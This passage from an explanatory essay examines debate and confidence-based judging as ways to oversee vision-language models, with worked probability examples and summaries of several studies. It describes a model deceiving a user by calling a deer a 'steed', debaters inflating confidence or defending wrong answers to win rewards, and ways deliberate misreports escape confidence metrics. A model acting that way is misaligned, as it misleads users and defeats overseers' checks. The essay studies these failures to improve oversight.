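Mistakes by such a judge can spread to models trained on its output. Adhikari and Lapata trained two VLMs on the judge's explanations and tested them on benchmarks left out of training. Average accuracy rose from 63.2% to 67.5% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 45.3% to 52.1% for the older LLaVA-1.5. The explanations were therefore good enough to learn from overall, but any misreading the judge accepted also became training data.

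Fang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Debate with Images*, took the opposite approach and had debaters support their arguments with evidence from the image. The debaters argue about whether another model's answer to a user is deceptive. They can draw a box around part of the image, zoom in, sketch on it or estimate distances, and the judge sees the original image and the results alongside the arguments. In one example, a model tells a user who cares about space that a kitchen is very spacious. A debater can use the distance estimates to show that a wide-angle lens makes the room look larger than it is.

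They tested the method on a benchmark of 1,013 cases. GPT-4o judging alone agreed with the human labels 61% of the time and missed half of the deceptive answers. Debate raised its accuracy by a factor of 1.25, to about 77%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% alone, so debate roughly made up for using a weaker judge.

### Backing the more confident debater

Suppose two equally skilled VLMs disagree about whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Exactly one of them is right. The judge can't see the X-ray and finds both arguments equally good, so the judge backs whichever debater is more confident and tosses a coin if they are equally confident. The judge's chance of being right is then:

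P(the right debater is more confident) + ½ × P(both are equally confident)

This is the definition of the type-2 AUROC, where the right debater gives the correct answer and the wrong debater gives the incorrect one. If the debaters' confidence behaves in debates as it does elsewhere, the judge's accuracy when they disagree equals the debaters' type-2 AUROC.

For example, say that each debater is "sure" of 70% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones.

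| Right debater | Wrong debater | Share of debates | Judge is right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Unsure | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% | 56% |
| Unsure | Sure | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% | 0% |
| Sure | Sure | 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% | 7% |
| Unsure | Unsure | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | 12% |

The last column adds up to 75%. With two levels of confidence, the total is always one half plus half the difference between the two rates, here 0.5 + (0.7 − 0.2)/2. If the debaters are sure of right and wrong answers equally often, the difference is zero and the judge is right 50% of the time, no matter how well the debaters see.

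Better vision makes disagreements rarer but does not help the judge settle them. If each debater is right with probability a and their errors are independent, the accuracy of the whole procedure is:

a² + 2a(1 − a) × AUROC

If each debater is independently right on 80% of the images, both are right on 64% and they disagree on 32%. A judge who settles the disagreements using confidence with an AUROC of 0.75 is right on 88% of the images. With an AUROC of 0.5, the judge is right on 80%, the same as one debater alone. Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence on the Korean ultrasound cases had an AUROC of 0.53, so a judge relying on confidence like that would gain almost nothing from the debate.

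### Where the derivation breaks down

**Debaters can use the confidence scale differently.** Suppose one model reports 95% confidence when it is right and 90% when it is wrong, while another reports 80% and 60%, and the first is right in only half of their disagreements. Each model has a perfect type-2 AUROC of 1.0 on its own answers, but a judge who trusts the more confident debater will always back the first. A judge who knows both models' records could convert their ratings into chances of being right, but this correction can fail on new kinds of images, as Ferdous found.

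Debate may also create such habits. If training rewards a debater for winning and the judge favours confidence, the debater does best by always reporting 100% confidence. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was stated overconfidently. This gives a debater a reason to admit doubt, provided the opponent can show the judge that the confidence was misplaced.

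**Disagreements are concentrated on hard images.** A model can raise its type-2 AUROC over many images by being less confident about blurred ones. In a debate both models look at the same image, so this doesn't help the judge choose between them. Suppose half the images are clear and half are blurred, and each debater is right on 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the blurred ones and always reports those percentages as its confidence. Each debater's type-2 AUROC over all the images is 0.75, the same as in the X-ray example. But the two debaters report the same number in every debate, so the judge can only guess which is right when they disagree. If their errors are independent, 83% of the disagreements are about blurred images.

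In ordinary tests, stated confidence could be informative largely because it reflects which images are hard. To find out whether confidence will help a judge, a developer should therefore calculate the AUROC from pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, where one debater was right and the other wrong. Few of the figures for VLMs come from such comparisons.

**Two models can misread an image in the same way.** They then agree, so there is no debate to alert the judge. If two debaters are each right on 80% of images and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4%. If they share most of their errors, so that both are wrong on 15%, they disagree on only 10%. With an AUROC of 0.75, the procedure is then right on 82.5% of images, compared with 88% when the errors are independent. A perfect judge could raise the 82.5% only to 85%.

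Models with similar encoders or training data seem likely to make the same errors. Two debaters shown a familiar object with an unusual number of parts might well both give the usual number, which was the typical mistake in the *CounterCount* experiments. Adhikari and Lapata found that their two most accurate models disagreed with each other the least, so debate may have fewer disagreements to draw on as models improve.

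**The debaters may differ in accuracy.** If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, with independent errors, the more accurate debater is right in 79% of their disagreements. A judge who always sides with the more accurate debater does better than one who follows confidence with an AUROC of 0.75. Adhikari and Lapata saw worse results when the two models differed greatly in accuracy, as Molmo-7B-O and Qwen2.5-VL did on MME.

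### Confidence in experiments with several models

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, used almost the same rule as the judge in the derivation. They studied pairs of text-only models, so errors of seeing played no part. When two models disagree, their system picks the answer with the higher confidence and calculates the chance that it is right. With confidences c₁ and c₂, where c₁ is higher:

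confidence in the chosen answer = c₁(1 − c₂) / [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)]

If one model is 90% confident and the other 60%, the result is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or 86%. If both are 90% confident, the result is 50%.

Before applying the formula, Elahi and colleagues adjusted each model's confidence to match its accuracy on separate questions, which accounts for differences in how models report confidence. To test whether two models provide independent evidence, they also fitted a factor that scales the combined evidence. The best factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, with a median of 0.65. Multiplying the log odds in the example by 0.65 lowers the probability from 86% to 76%. Even when two models give different answers, the difference in their confidence is therefore weaker evidence for the judge than it seems.

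After two models exchanged reasoning once, they did worse on four of five sets of questions and better on the fifth, which had university-level questions. Elahi and colleagues got better results by keeping a model's first answer unless the exchange had clearly raised its confidence, and then combining the two models' confidence. They measured the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a user discards more and more of the least confident ones. For both stated confidence and a score based on token probabilities, this average was typically about 2 points higher than with a debate held only when the models disagreed. The measure rises with both accuracy and type-2 sensitivity, so it doesn't isolate the quality of the confidence.

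*DREAM* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) returns images to the debate and varies their resolution. Three copies of a VLM first answer the question separately, one with the image at half size, one at normal size and one at double size. The system measures each copy's uncertainty from the token probabilities of its response, not from its stated confidence, and uses these scores to decide which resolutions each copy gets in the debate. If a copy is much less certain after three rounds than it was earlier, the system restores its earlier answer, on the theory that the other copies' arguments led it to abandon a correct reading of the image.

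Across six benchmarks, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary debate for the four main models, but by only 0.1 for a fifth, older model. Nguyen and colleagues separated the effects in three models. Choosing the resolution accounted for 0.7 to 1.3 points, and most of the rest came from restoring answers. When every copy had the same resolution, changing it made little difference, with average accuracy at 49.7% at half size and 49.5% at double size.

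The gain from restoring answers looks fragile. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 48.3% of the questions correctly without restoring any answers, and 50.2% with the chosen cut-off for restoring them. With a cut-off twice as high, which restores fewer answers, it got only 45.3% right. Raising the cut-off should shrink the gain but not turn it into a loss, so part of the gain may be luck in the choice of cut-off.

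Their results also suggest that answers are less reliable when confident copies disagree. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 66.6% of the questions when all the copies were confident and agreed, but on only 37.5% when confident copies disagreed. The second group probably contains harder questions, which fits the expectation that copies disagree more often on hard images or problems. However, it is unclear how the system sorted these cases, because the study's main rule counts a copy as confident only if its uncertainty is at least one standard deviation below the group's average. At most one of three copies can meet that condition unless all three scores are identical.

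### Handing cases to people

Many systems use confidence more simply, by accepting the answers a model is sure of and sending the rest to a person. This compares confidence between different images, so knowing which images are hard is useful. If a model reports 95% on every clear image and 60% on every blurred one, its confidence was no help to a debate judge, but it can help a clinic choose which images to send to a radiologist. If the clinic sends the blurred half of 1,000 images, the radiologist receives 200 of the model's 225 errors, compared with about 112 if the clinic sends a random half.

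The person also has to treat the model's report sensibly. Steyvers and Peters explain that people rely heavily on verbal expressions of doubt, which language models rarely use, so they may trust an answer even more than the model's overconfident rating would justify. Non-experts are especially likely to be swayed by superficial features, such as the length of an answer. A radiologist who reads the model's confident description first may check the scan less carefully than one who starts with the scan.

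### Agents that report what a screen shows

Some AI agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, then clicking and typing. An overseer often reads only the agent's written log. If the agent misreads "payment failed" as "payment sent", it will log that the payment went through and base later steps on the mistake.

Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that reads each screen correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, reads 20 screens without a mistake in 67% of runs. Suppose it is sure of 70% of its correct readings and 20% of its wrong ones, and stops to ask a person whenever it is unsure. It would finish 92% of runs without an unnoticed misreading, but interrupt the person about six times per run. An overseer might accept that for bank transfers but not for routine searches. Better type-2 sensitivity would reduce the interruptions without letting more errors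 through.

Errors in reading a screen are also less independent than this calculation assumes. An agent that can't read a small grey warning will probably miss it every time it appears, and a second agent built on the same model may miss it too.

### Checking the image instead of trusting the report

The strongest reply to all this is that an overseer rarely has to rely on confidence alone. A judge can ask follow-up questions, look at part of the image or check a claim some other way. If the judge can settle a share v of the disagreements with certainty and backs the more confident debater in the rest, the judge's accuracy is:

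v + (1 − v) × AUROC

If 60% of the disagreements can be checked, accuracy reaches 80% even with an AUROC of 0.5, and 90% with an AUROC of 0.75. In many settings, making more claims checkable will be easier than training a model to judge its own vision.

Follow-up questions help because a false description has to fit everything else in the picture. In the cat-or-dog game, for example, the liar's blade of grass had to continue elsewhere in the image. They work best against someone who knows the truth and has to invent details. A model that has misread a chart may answer every question consistently because all its answers come from the same misreading. Questions from the judge alone were also a weak safeguard in Adhikari and Lapata's experiments, where consultants mostly won more often than they were right.

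Showing the judge a piece of the image is a more direct check. Adhikari and Lapata suggest it for future work, and the digit experiments show how much a judge can learn from a few real pixels. If an opponent has to point to a region, the judge also doesn't have to search the whole picture. But the judge must be able to read that region, and another VLM with a similar encoder may misread the enlarged image as the debaters did. When Nguyen and colleagues used Fang and colleagues' method to answer ordinary questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 41.4% of the time, compared with 45.2% when it answered directly. The method was designed to detect deception, so this isn't a fair test of how well it does that, but it does show that zooming in and citing regions doesn't necessarily improve a model's perception.

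Independent checks avoid this problem if they fail for different reasons than the model does. A bank's records show whether a payment went through, even if the agent misread the screen. A program can compare the total on a scanned invoice with the sum of its lines, and a nurse can take a second X-ray from another angle.

Work on text tasks suggests that having the chance to check claims matters a great deal. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics once the judge was capable enough. An earlier version of the paper reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and advises developers to find out whether a judge uses a criticism to verify the answer or takes it as testimony. A judge told that line 12 of a program contains an error can read that line, but a judge told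 that the third bar in an unseen chart is at 40 cannot check the bar.

### Honest errors and deliberate misreports

A debater can be wrong because it misread the image, as in the cases so far, or because it read the image correctly and then misdescribed it. Fang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a small deer. A user says that it shows a rare steed from their hometown, which they cherish, and asks the model to confirm this. A model that takes the animal for a horse has misread the image. A model that calls it a deer when asked neutrally, but tells this user it is a steed, has misled them about something it could identify.

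d′, meta-d′ and type-2 AUROC can't separate these cases, because they use only the answer, the confidence and the truth. Suppose two models each call 20 of 100 deer "steeds", always with 95% confidence. One misreads the photographs and the other is agreeing with the user. If their other answers and ratings are the same, so are all their scores. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers in a vision test will likewise appear to have a low d′. One that reports lower confidence whenever it lies would even earn a good type-2 AUROC.

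An experimenter can distinguish them by keeping the image the same and changing the model's reasons for giving a particular answer. The experimenter shows the model the photograph many times with a neutral question and many times with the user's story, because a model's answer can change by chance even when the prompt stays the same. If the model says "deer" in 98 of 100 neutral trials and "steed" in 90 of 100 with the story, poor vision can't explain the difference.

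This still doesn't establish intent. The user's story is also information that could change how the model interprets an unclear picture, much as expectations affect what people see. Fang and colleagues define deception as deliberate, but deciding whether a particular answer meets that definition takes judgement. Independent raters who didn't know which model had answered or how the case was designed agreed with the benchmark's original labels 85% of the time.

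Looking inside the model doesn't settle the question either. A probe might find that the encoder's vectors clearly distinguish deer from horses, but that information may never reach the answer, as in the *Grid2Matrix* experiments. This can happen even when the model has no reason to mislead anyone.

A debate can also turn an honest error into a misreport. A debater may misread a chart, defend its answer for a round and then see from its opponent's argument that it was wrong. If only winning earns a reward, the debater does better to keep defending the answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can justify it, but they warn that debate becomes useless if claiming ignorance always wins. A judge who can't see the chart has to decide from the debaters' words alone whether it is too unclear to read.
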